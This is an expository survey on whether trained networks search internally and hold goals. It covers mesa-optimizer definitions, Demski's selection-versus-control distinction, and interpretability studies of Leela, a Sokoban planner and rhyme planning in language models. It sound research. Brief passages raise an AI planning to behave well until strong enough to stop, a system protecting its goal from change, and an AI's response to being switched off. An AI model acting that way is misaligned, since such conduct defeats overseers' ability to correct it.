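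Lehman and Stanley write both that the method "explicitly maximizes novelty" and that it has "no explicit objective". If an objective is whatever score a search uses to compare candidates, novelty is one, though an unusual one because the score changes as the search goes on. The first robot to stop in a corner of the maze scores high and the fiftieth scores very low, so the search favours some behaviours at any given moment but has no fixed target. People also supplied some knowledge of the task. They chose to describe a robot's behaviour by its final position, and the program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit so that it can stop when one does.

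A further experiment helps to show that novelty search reached the exit as a by-product of exploring an enclosed space, rather than as a behavioural goal. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because there were now easier ways to end up somewhere new. Scoring by closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2 of 100 runs, and Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is the better method in general. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they make the broader claim that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the path that leads to them.

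Each network that solved the maze turns sensor readings into forces that push and turn the robot, and nobody gave it a procedure for comparing routes. So a search that wasn't aimed at the exit produced controllers that could reach it, apparently without searching. But all the robots started from the same place, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would reach the exit from elsewhere, as a robot with a robust behavioural goal should.

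### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people mix up search and goals partly because they use "optimization" for two kinds of process. In *Selection vs Control*, he describes a selection process as one that can try any candidate, get feedback on it and try another. Trying one candidate doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one trajectory. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course as it flies, but each adjustment affects where it can still go, and it can't fly a second time to compare results. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay by another writer, illustrates selection with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back until she found the target.

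It is easier to measure how well a selection process has done than how well a missile has, because the process's options can be listed. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to drive five blocks from the centre of the city, and ten of them end at the destination. A planner that returns one of the ten has done what a random choice would do about 1% of the time. For a missile, somebody has to decide which other paths it might have taken before judging how impressive its hit was.

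Demski lists examples of control from simple to complex, and believes that systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the first example that uses search, a chess program. The list starts with a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors and no way to act on what they might detect, followed by a thermostat, which has both. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat with no target written down inside it. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it can probably calculate its course from formulas without comparing plans. The chess program combines control and search, because it can't take back a move in the game but can examine and discard thousands of moves before choosing one.

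A controller that contains a search runs that search in a model but acts on the world. As one of Demski's readers pointed out, a system with a bad enough model may search successfully and still not optimize anything outside itself. For example, a car that plans perfect routes on a ten-year-old map and follows them may never arrive. This is a second reason why search alone doesn't give a system a behavioural goal. The first was that a system can search without acting, as the route planner did.

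Some cases are harder to classify. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds can try them all and compare the results, which resembles selection, but she loses money on every bad one. Demski calls this control because every choice has real consequences. An AI agent that can test its changes on a copy of a website is closer to selection than one that has to edit the live site. Demski does not claim a formal definition, and he ends his essay still somewhat confused about the distinction.

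### Objections to defining optimizers by search

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires internal search, so it excludes control processes that work some other way. They intended to exclude bottle caps, but Demski objects that the definition also excludes plants and possibly guided missiles, which are much more capable than bottle caps. AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that it isn't obvious what "internal search" means for a network shaped by many small adjustments during training. People may not qualify either, since presumably no part of the brain contains an explicit score for the rest of the brain to maximise.

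Tom Everitt, who studies the incentives of AI systems, questioned whether the definition picks out the systems whose objectives best predict their behaviour. Suppose a network has learned to estimate how many points each action in a video game will lead to, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. As long as its estimates remain accurate in new situations, we can predict what it will do by assuming that it is trying to score points. A second system uses a learned model of the game to search for high-scoring plans. If that model is wrong in unfamiliar situations, the plans will go wrong too, and the system's objective will be less useful for predicting its behaviour than the first system's, even though the second system searches more.

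One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that looking inside a system helps us to work out when a prediction will fail. If we know that a system plans with a learned model, we can check the model. If we know only that its past behaviour was consistent with some goal, we don't know why it was consistent, so we can't tell how long that will last. The co-author also wasn't sure that Everitt's first network does no search, because it picks the highest-scoring action from a list. (The image classifier searches in the same very thin sense.)

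These are good reasons to study internal search, but they don't make it a requirement for having a goal. Demski suggests that systems with and without internal search may be dangerous in different ways. A powerful controller with no internal search could still push the world towards a harmful outcome, but it wouldn't do so by explicitly planning to behave well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. He adds that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to be confident about this.

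### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to attribute goals to a system without looking inside it. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat the system as having beliefs and goals, work out what it should therefore do, and predict that it will do that. A strong player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program knows the rules and wants to win, although hardly anyone could predict it from the voltages in its chips. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way really does have goals. Drawing on Dennett, Everitt applied this approach to a tree, which behaves as if it were trying to catch as much sunlight as possible. The approach applies equally whether the tree works out where to grow its leaves or evolution did so beforehand.

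Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar approach in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. On this account, search is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. Many people are goal-directed without a fixed goal built into their brains. A program could search through its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, and nobody would think it was pursuing a goal. One reader replied that this counterexample depends on how the actions are named, and asked for one that doesn't. The route planner may be a better example.

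Shah illustrates his account with two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One uses minimax, a search that works through every continuation, assuming both players choose their best moves. The other looks up each position in a table of correct moves. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, minimax still plays perfectly, while the table plays terribly. Shah concludes that the minimax program looks as though it is trying to win and the table doesn't.

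Whether minimax adapts better than a lookup table depends on which circumstances change. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a table can cover all of them and handle an unusual opponent as well as minimax does. But reversing the rules, so that three in a row loses, changes what counts as winning. Minimax can take the new rule as an input, which the table cannot do. An observer who thought the minimax program wanted three in a row would wrongly predict that it would keep trying for it. The example shows that a search can accept a new objective, which is different from keeping an old one.

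We also risk attributing goals to a system only because we don't understand it. Shah points out that people once explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions, and that the theory of natural selection gave them more detailed predictions. If "it has a goal" is only our best guess, it is weak support for predictions about extreme situations, such as what an AI system would do if someone tried to switch it off. It is much better support if assuming that goal has already led to correct predictions of the system's behaviour in many unfamiliar situations. Researchers have since tried to measure this predictive success.

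In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) finds the intentional stance insufficient and proposes looking for six abilities instead: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Planning is the closest of these to search. A system might plan well over a few minutes but have little of the other five, so on Ngo's account, evidence of search would only partly settle whether the system has goals.

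### Subgoals without a final goal

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* that a system could have many behavioural goals without having one that governs the others. Much writing about advanced AI assumes that a capable system will have a "wrapper", an outer layer that contains a fixed final goal and decides when to use each of the system's abilities. Those abilities involve powerful optimization for subgoals, such as winning an argument or proving a theorem. Nostalgebraist asks why a system would need a wrapper to be good at these. A builder can be excellent at planning kitchens and at chess without doing both for the sake of a further, fixed goal.

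People often defend the assumption by saying that a system with a fixed final goal would protect that goal from change. Nostalgebraist accepts this but points out that it applies only to a system that already has such a goal, so it can't explain why training would produce one. Nostalgebraist, who is uncertain about morality and open to persuasion, also suggests that an advanced AI might be similar. A commenter agrees that systems trained on complex rewards would have this kind of uncertainty by default, but is less sure that a system much smarter than the people talking to it would be open to persuasion by them.

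One could reply, based on Wentworth's argument about compression, that training might favour one compact search procedure with a simple objective over many habits for different situations. But the procedure he describes can be used with many objectives, so compression wouldn't explain why it was always used with the same one.

### Whether capable control needs search

The best argument against treating search and goals as separate is that the systems people care most about may have both. Demski himself says that the best way known to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Thermostats and simple driving rules work because a person or a training process prepared them for the disturbances they meet. A long task may involve too many possible disturbances to prepare for.

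The city has 220 blocks of road between neighbouring crossings, so there are about 4.1 billion ways for five of them to be closed at once. A planner with an up-to-date map can deal with any of these by examining at most 121 crossings. A trained policy would need closures among its inputs, and it would have to generalise from the combinations it was trained on. It might do this quite well, because many closures need only a short detour. It would be more likely to fail where closures create a long dead end and the car has to drive away from its destination first, as the robots in the maze did. Millidge described the same dependence on generalisation in amortised systems.

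If this is right, the cell for goals without search will contain mostly simple systems and systems in familiar surroundings. Combined with Soares's claim that long tasks require a system to keep steering towards an outcome, it implies that systems able to complete long tasks will tend to have both goals and search. The chess results are consistent with this, because tree search improved even strong networks, although those networks played well without it. Demski's remark is only about the methods people know, so it doesn't rule out another kind of controller doing as well.

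The argument gives us a reason to expect search in a system that reliably achieves difficult outcomes over a long period, but no reason to expect such outcomes from every system that searches. The route planner, for example, would still print its answer and stop if it had a faster processor and a better map.

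## Whether trained networks search within a single pass

Search and good heuristics can produce the same answers, so researchers have looked for search in the activations of networks that play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles and write rhyming verse. They have found several good cases of look-ahead, in which a representation of a future move or word affects the choice of the current one. They have found much less evidence that networks compare alternatives.

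### What experiments on activations can prove

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a particular fact, such as the square where a piece will land two moves from now, from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe on a driving network might predict the car's position three blocks from now only because the car is on a long straight road. A powerful probe may also compute the fact itself, so researchers often train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

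Activation patching, which Nikankin and colleagues used on arithmetic, tests whether the network uses the information. If copying activations from one run into another changes the output, the output depended on something stored in those activations. Patching doesn't show what the network calculates from the information. It can also miss information that the network stores in several places, because an intact copy may be enough to produce the usual output.

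Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting some of its numbers to zero. If performance drops, that part probably contributed. But performance may also drop because the zeros are unlike anything that occurred in training, so a careful experimenter also removes comparable parts and checks that doing so reduces performance less. A related method, steering, adds or subtracts a pattern of activations to strengthen or weaken a concept.

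These methods can show that a network represents a future move and that its choice depends on that representation, but they don't detect search itself. To show search, a researcher also has to find representations of rejected options and a mechanism that compares them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network, which plays well without an outer search program, is the most closely studied case in chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move.

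Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 might hold information about the rook move before the rook gets there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

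They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives to the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares, which exclude the first move's destination and the square they had changed, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. If Leela had started at 50%, the first reduction would take it to about 13% and the second to about 37%.

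The important square also changes from layer to layer. Early in the network it is the square the researchers changed, in the middle it is the third move's destination, and near the end it is the first move's destination. We would expect this order if the network works out what a rook could do on h4 and then uses the result to decide on the knight move.

Leela has 360 attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. In one head in layer 12, Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single number that controls how much information passes from the third move's destination to the first's. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

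Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. Blocking information from the third move's destination in the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

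This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only for puzzles that were likely to bring it out. They were hard, each had one best line, and Leela had solved all of them. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues tested only the correct line of play, so they don't claim that Leela compares lines.

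### Two lines of play at once

Cruz extended the work to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* before taking up the question of comparison. Probes could still detect the destination of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but with low accuracy. The head that passes information back from the third move also does so from the fifth. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances instead of having a separate rule for each.

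The mechanism depends heavily on the pattern of moves. It responds strongly when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves to a different square, but hardly responds when the player's next move is to the same square as the opponent's reply. Some heads matter more when checkmate is near, and others when it isn't.

To test whether Leela compares moves, Cruz found 609 positions with two good first moves, to each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. For example, one line might start with a knight move and continue with a rook move, while the other starts with a queen move and continues with a bishop move. In such a case, patching the destination of the bishop move often made Leela more likely to play the knight move, and patching the destination of the rook move often made the queen move more likely. Leela's choice between the first moves therefore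 depends on what would follow each of them, including the one it doesn't play.

This is the best evidence that Leela compares alternatives. But the experiment covered only positions where Leela already rated two lines about equally, and it didn't identify a score for either line. Cruz also couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A heuristic such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4" also depends on h4, so patching that square would disrupt it similarly. One head that works for many squares and at several distances is harder to explain as a collection of narrow rules, but it could be part of a fairly general rule.

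### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

If Leela chose its moves by search, it should prefer a line that it had followed to checkmate over the alternatives. But Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move and the final output did not. They fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped there. Overall, play improved with depth, from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 at the end.

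About 87% of these "forgotten puzzles" involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network ended up preferring a quiet move. Almost half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, since patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

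Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's late layers favour safe play. They measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved factors such as king safety, and found a shift from attack to caution near the end. When they steered one of the last layers to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so this doesn't mean that Leela is too cautious in ordinary games.

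The training objective, which was to match the results of a tree search, does not explain the mistakes either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the policy's top-ranked move.

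Leela therefore doesn't reliably choose moves according to its own evaluation of where they lead. Look-ahead seems to be one influence among several, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it. The language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied did arithmetic in a similar way, with many heuristics each adding some support for an answer, but in Leela one of the contributions comes from looking at future moves.

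### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

The most detailed account of something like search inside a network comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes impossible to solve. It therefore helps to work out a route before moving.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play Sokoban well from rewards alone, without a built-in program for predicting the results of moves. Its computation is not strictly a single pass, because it runs the same three layers three times before each move and carries activations over to the next move, so it can build a plan over several turns. Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to find the plan in the activations and suggested that the network searches from both ends of a route. Taufeeque,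 Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then identified the individual activations that hold the plan and many of the weights that build it.

The activations under study form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number per square of the board. In 59 of these, the path channels, a high number marks a future movement. A high number in a "box-right" channel, for example, means the network will push a box right from that square. If a box needs to go down two squares and then right two, the plan appears as high numbers on two squares in a "box-down" channel and on the next two squares in a "box-right" channel.

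The network builds such a plan as follows:

1. It raises the numbers on squares next to boxes and targets, which creates short pieces of possible routes.
2. Small patterns of weights extend these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a route also spread these negative numbers back along it, which weakens a route that leads nowhere and lets another grow.
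4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. Another group of channels picks out the next step of the plan, which becomes the network's move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by interfering with them. In one level, the network extended a route back from the target, hit a dead end, and found another route. When the researchers forced the negative numbers near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned a path through the wall. In another level, with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

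Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous turn cut the network's success rate at solving levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of the difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the success rate by 41.3%. The network evidently depends on the plan it stores in the path channels.

Extra time helps too. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, showing the network the first image of a level ten times before it moves improves its success rate by 4.7%. An earlier study had found that it often pauses for a few steps of its own accord, and that the plan changes faster during those pauses. The method also extends beyond the size of board used in training, which was ten squares by ten. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a level on a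 board forty squares by forty. (This required a replacement output stage, because the original fits only one board size.)

The network is doing search, even though no programmer wrote the procedure, because it represents alternative routes, gives them strengths, and chooses among them based on those strengths. The routes grow in parallel and compete at the squares where they conflict. Unlike A∗, the network doesn't keep a list of places to examine or add up the length of each route.

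### Whether the Sokoban network has a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that their network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite its internal planning and what they describe as a learned value function, which estimates how good each action is. They add that the learned value differs from the training reward.

The difference concerns route length. In training, the network received 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. The numbers in the path channels don't include this step penalty. The network usually prefers a shorter route anyway, because a shorter route tends to connect box and target first. Breadth-first search finds short routes for a similar reason, without needing a score for length. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

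Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The network meets the first requirement well, but the second is more doubtful. Some of its channels represent where the targets are, and positive numbers spread outwards from the targets, but a map of the targets is not a score for outcomes. The numbers in the path channels are more like a score, but Taufeeque and colleagues say only that they "bear similarities to" an internal value function.

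The objective may instead lie in the weights that make routes grow from targets and stop at walls, which would make it part of the search procedure rather than a separate component that the procedure uses. A person could write an ordinary program this way, building "head for the targets" into every line and leaving no separate function to replace. Whether that counts as an explicit objective depends on how strictly we read the definition. Describing the finding as "a network that learned to search for one kind of outcome" leaves less room for dispute.

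The network has a behavioural goal, since it gets boxes onto targets in a wide range of levels without being told to at the start of each one. But the goal has no clear meaning outside the puzzle. The network's input is a small coloured grid in which a target is a red square, and it can only move up, down, left or right. It would not recognise a box or a target in a photograph of a real warehouse. Its goal is also not independent, because the network has only one task.

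The mismatch between the Sokoban network's learned value and its reward is also mild, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a network that had learned to look for red things would go to the wrong place, whereas the Sokoban network still pushes boxes onto targets and may only take a longer route. Reward-based training can therefore produce an internal search for a fixed kind of outcome, but we can infer little from this network about which outcomes a more general system would search for.

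### Optimisation without actions

A network could also optimise something internally without acting. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can fit a line to examples in their input, which is a small amount of learning within a single pass. Suppose the input contains two examples of (x, y), (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict y when x = 3. The examples follow the rule y = wx, but w changes from one input to the next, so the network can't store its value during training.

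Gradient descent could find w by starting at 0 and repeating the step

w ← w + η · Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ, summed over the examples

The part in brackets is the error on one example. With a step size η of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for x = 3 is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, approaching the correct answer of 6.

After the first step, the prediction is η · Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x), a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by the dot product of its x with the new x. A simple attention layer can compute a sum of this form, so one layer could carry out one step and later layers could carry out more.

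A network that does this uses a score to improve a candidate rule, much as a training program uses one to improve a network. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore described it as mesa-optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues object that it is not agentic, which seems right, since the process only produces a number and does nothing to bring about an outcome. Jenner and colleagues note that research of this kind has used models trained specially for simple problems. It shows that a network can optimise during a pass, but a language model in ordinary use may not do so.

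### Language models that write towards a later word

A good choice of token may depend on a word that comes later, and rhyme is a natural test of whether a language model takes that word into account. A poet who waits until the end of a line to choose the rhyme may find that no word fits, so it helps to choose it early and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the best-known example in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Before it began that line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. (A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers associate with a particular word or idea.) When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed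 the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

The future rhyme therefore influenced the words that led up to it, which is look-ahead. The model also represented two candidates, and suppressing one led it to use the other. However, this doesn't show that it tried out a line for each word and compared the results. Both words might have been activated by association, "rabbit" because rabbits go with carrots and "habit" because it sounds like "grab it", and the model might have used the one with the stronger association.

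Nainani and colleagues developed a stricter and more general test for planning. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word. They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Given the same couplet, Gemma completed the rhyme with "a crunchy habit", but no feature met the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the final word.

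The same model gave mixed results when it wrote short programs. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 because indexing starts at 0. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma preceding it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Elsewhere the model improvised, sometimes within the same program. The researchers left some cases undecided, such as when the later word already appeared in the prompt and the model might only have been copying it.

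### How far ahead language models plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters plan one word ahead. The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to plan for "accountant" before choosing "a" or "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a".

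Hanna and Ameisen count a representation of a later word as planning only if it also shapes the words before it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called. In the accountant example, suppressing the features for "accountant" made the model less likely to write "an". When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger made "an" more likely. This worked even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got the answer wrong, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

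One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and produce it in two parts without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences about how many dogs are left, where a ready-made phrase is less likely. The reply is reasonable, but planning one word ahead involves much less than following several lines of play. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, though they found a rhyme more than half the time.

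A model's ability to plan doesn't depend on its size alone. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested fourteen models from three families on rhyming couplets. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". Copying the activations at the rhyme word itself worked well in most models, as we would expect if a model looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme.

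The line break was the more informative place, since a model might prepare the rhyme there before starting the new line. Probes could read rhyme information there in the largest model of each family. Yet patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of second lines switched to the other rhyme at the most effective layer. The effect was close to zero in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. From probes alone, Ma and Rui might have concluded that all three models plan at the line break.

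Most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B was traced to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. The result rests on only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. The experiment also measured only whether the second line switched to the other rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the model had settled on a particular word. The model may carry forward only the sound that the line has to end with.

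For longer stretches of text, the evidence comes mainly from probes. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a model's next paragraph from its activations at the preceding paragraph break. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the reconstruction was about as close to the real paragraph as a continuation generated from that paragraph's first five tokens. A similar attempt to recover the outline of a whole answer mostly found its general subject. In a model with 9 billion parameters, little information about the next paragraph's topic was detectable before the break. These models may represent roughly what comes next, but nothing in the results suggests that they compare alternative paragraphs.

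All these language models are small or old by 2026 standards. Larger models may well plan further ahead, since planning one word ahead improved with size in the Qwen family. But the difference between Gemma and the larger Llama model is a reason not to assume this.

### The five tests applied

The table lists look-ahead separately from the five tests for search. "Not shown" means these experiments did not establish the property, but the network may still have it.

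| Network | Look-ahead | Several candidates | Scored | Choice depends on scores | More computation helps | New objective redirects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Yes, in hard puzzles | Two lines, in selected positions | Not shown for whole lines | Not shown, though follow-ups affect the choice | No, the pass has a fixed length | No, it needs retraining |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, as partial routes | Yes, by strength of activation | Yes | Yes | Only to new target positions |
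| Regression within a pass | No | One at a time | Yes, by error | Yes | Yes, with more layers | Only to new examples |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhyming | Yes, to the end of the line | Two words | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhyming | Yes, at least for the sound | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes, by one word | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
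| Gemma-2-2B | In some programs, not in the couplet | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The Sokoban network comes closest to passing every test, and its design helps explain why. It runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its activations between moves, so it can keep extending a route until it reaches a target or a wall. Leela has to finish within 15 layers. These results are consistent with Millidge's doubt about powerful search in a pass of fixed length, although Leela shows that such a pass can do some look-ahead and perhaps a limited comparison.

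The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to interpret. Its plan is laid out on a grid matching the board, so researchers could see routes grow and compete. A language model has no such board, and nobody knows in advance what a rejected paragraph would look like in its activations. Some of the gaps in the table may therefore be comparisons that researchers haven't been able to find.

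## Whether written reasoning and repeated attempts are search

A language model can write down a step in its reasoning, check it, abandon it and try another. An outer program can also run the model many times and keep the best result. In both cases the candidates are visible as text, which makes search much easier to recognise than it is in the model's activations.

### A search in words

In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers with the four operations of arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model's written reasoning might go like this:

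| Written step | Role in the search |
|---|---|
| "I have 4, 7, 8 and 8, and I need 24." | Gives the starting state and the goal |
| "24 is 3 × 8, so a 3 would help." | Applies a heuristic |
| "7 − 4 = 3. Now I have 3, 8 and 8." | Takes an action and records the new state |
| "3 × 8 = 24, but an 8 is left over, and 24 and 8 make only 32, 16, 192 or 3." | Checks the goal and finds a dead end |
| "Back to 3, 8 and 8. 8 + 8 = 16, but 16 and 3 don't make 24 either." | Backs up one step and tries another action |
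| "Back to the start. 24 is also 4 × 6, so I need a 6 from 7, 8 and 8." | Drops the remaining options with a 3 and backs up further |
| "8 ÷ 8 = 1. Now I have 1, 4 and 7." | Tries a different first step |
| "7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24, with nothing left over." | Checks the goal and succeeds |

The first step applies one of four operations to one of six pairs of numbers, which gives 24 options if we count subtraction and division in one order only. The second step has 12 options and the third has 4, for a total of 1,152 sequences. The heuristic about factors of 24 lets the writer skip nearly all of them.

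A model that writes out several candidates, tests them and chooses based on the results is searching in the full sense, if the text guides its answer. But the model might have memorised the solution and written the dead ends only because people's written working usually includes some. An experimenter could check by editing the text, for example by changing the starting numbers halfway through or marking a good step as a failure. If the final answer stayed the same, the written search probably wasn't producing it.

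### Training a model on searches

People usually publish solutions without their failed attempts, so most text contains few examples of search. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn more from text that included the failures. The task was Countdown, a version of the 24 game with a variable target, here from 10 to 100.

Twelve search programs, all variants of breadth-first search or of depth-first search (which follows one line to its end before backing up), produced 500,000 searches as text, including every dead end. Only about 57% of the searches found a solution. One model with 250 million parameters learned from these searches, and an identical model learned from 500,000 correct solutions with no failed steps. On new problems, the first model solved 51.27% and the second 25.73%, although the first was trained on far fewer correct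 solutions.

The first model did slightly worse on average than the search programs, but its task was harder. It had to write out the result of each calculation itself, whereas an ordinary search program can rely on the computer to do the arithmetic, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search. The model also didn't simply copy one of the programs. Its overlap with the program it most resembled, measured by the states both visited, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

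The model therefore learned a direct search procedure from data, a possibility raised in the discussion of amortised optimisation. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further with rewards for correct answers, and it solved 36% of the problems that the search programs had failed to solve.

The main practical problem is that searches can be too long for the model. A search with five starting numbers could take 60,000 tokens, but the model could handle only 4,096. As *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains, heuristics keep the example searches short enough to fit, but the shorter searches find fewer solutions.

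### Backtracking without examples

Later reasoning models learned to backtrack without a collection of example searches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such model, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came from simple rules based on conditions such as whether the final answer matched the known one, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format. The rules gave no credit for any particular way of reasoning, but DeepSeek reported that the model came to write longer answers in which it went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches.

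Such a reward might favour backtracking because a second try can correct mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right on the first try, detects half of its mistakes, and gets 60% of those right on the second try. Its score rises from 60% to 72%, so training makes checking more likely. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before applying reinforcement learning.

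DeepSeek also tried to guide the reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, and reported that it didn't work well. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a piece of text can continue in vastly more ways. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre ones. Tree search also needs a good estimate of how promising an unfinished line is, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network that could judge half-finished reasoning. AlphaProof has an easier task here because a computer can check each step of a proof in Lean.

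How well reasoning models explore is a separate question from whether they explore at all. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that they wander, missing important candidates, inventing invalid ones and repeating themselves. In the 24 game, a model might never try 8 ÷ 8, use the same 8 twice, or return to 7 − 4 after that step has failed.

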